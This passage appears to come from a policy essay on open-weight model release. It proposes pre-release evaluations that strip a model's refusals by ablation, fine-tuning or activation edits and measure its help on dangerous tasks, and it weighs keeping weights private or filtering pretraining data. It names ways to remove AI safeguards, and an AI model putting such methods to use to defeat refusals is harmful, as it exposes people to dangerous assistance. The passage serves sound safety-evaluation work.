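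Tests could narrow part of this disagreement. Before release, a developer can remove a model's refusals, by ablation and by fine-tuning, and compare its performance on dangerous tasks with that of the best public models. Kuo and colleagues call for evaluations that include attacks without fine-tuning, and Agnihotri and colleagues recommend adding activation edits to evaluations. If the modified model offers no meaningful new help with dangerous tasks, the benefits of openness are a strong reason to release it. If it does, the developer could keep the model on its own servers, or filter the dangerous material from the pretraining data and test again. Publishing the aligned model without its base would not be enough, because an attacker could still ablate or fine-tune it.
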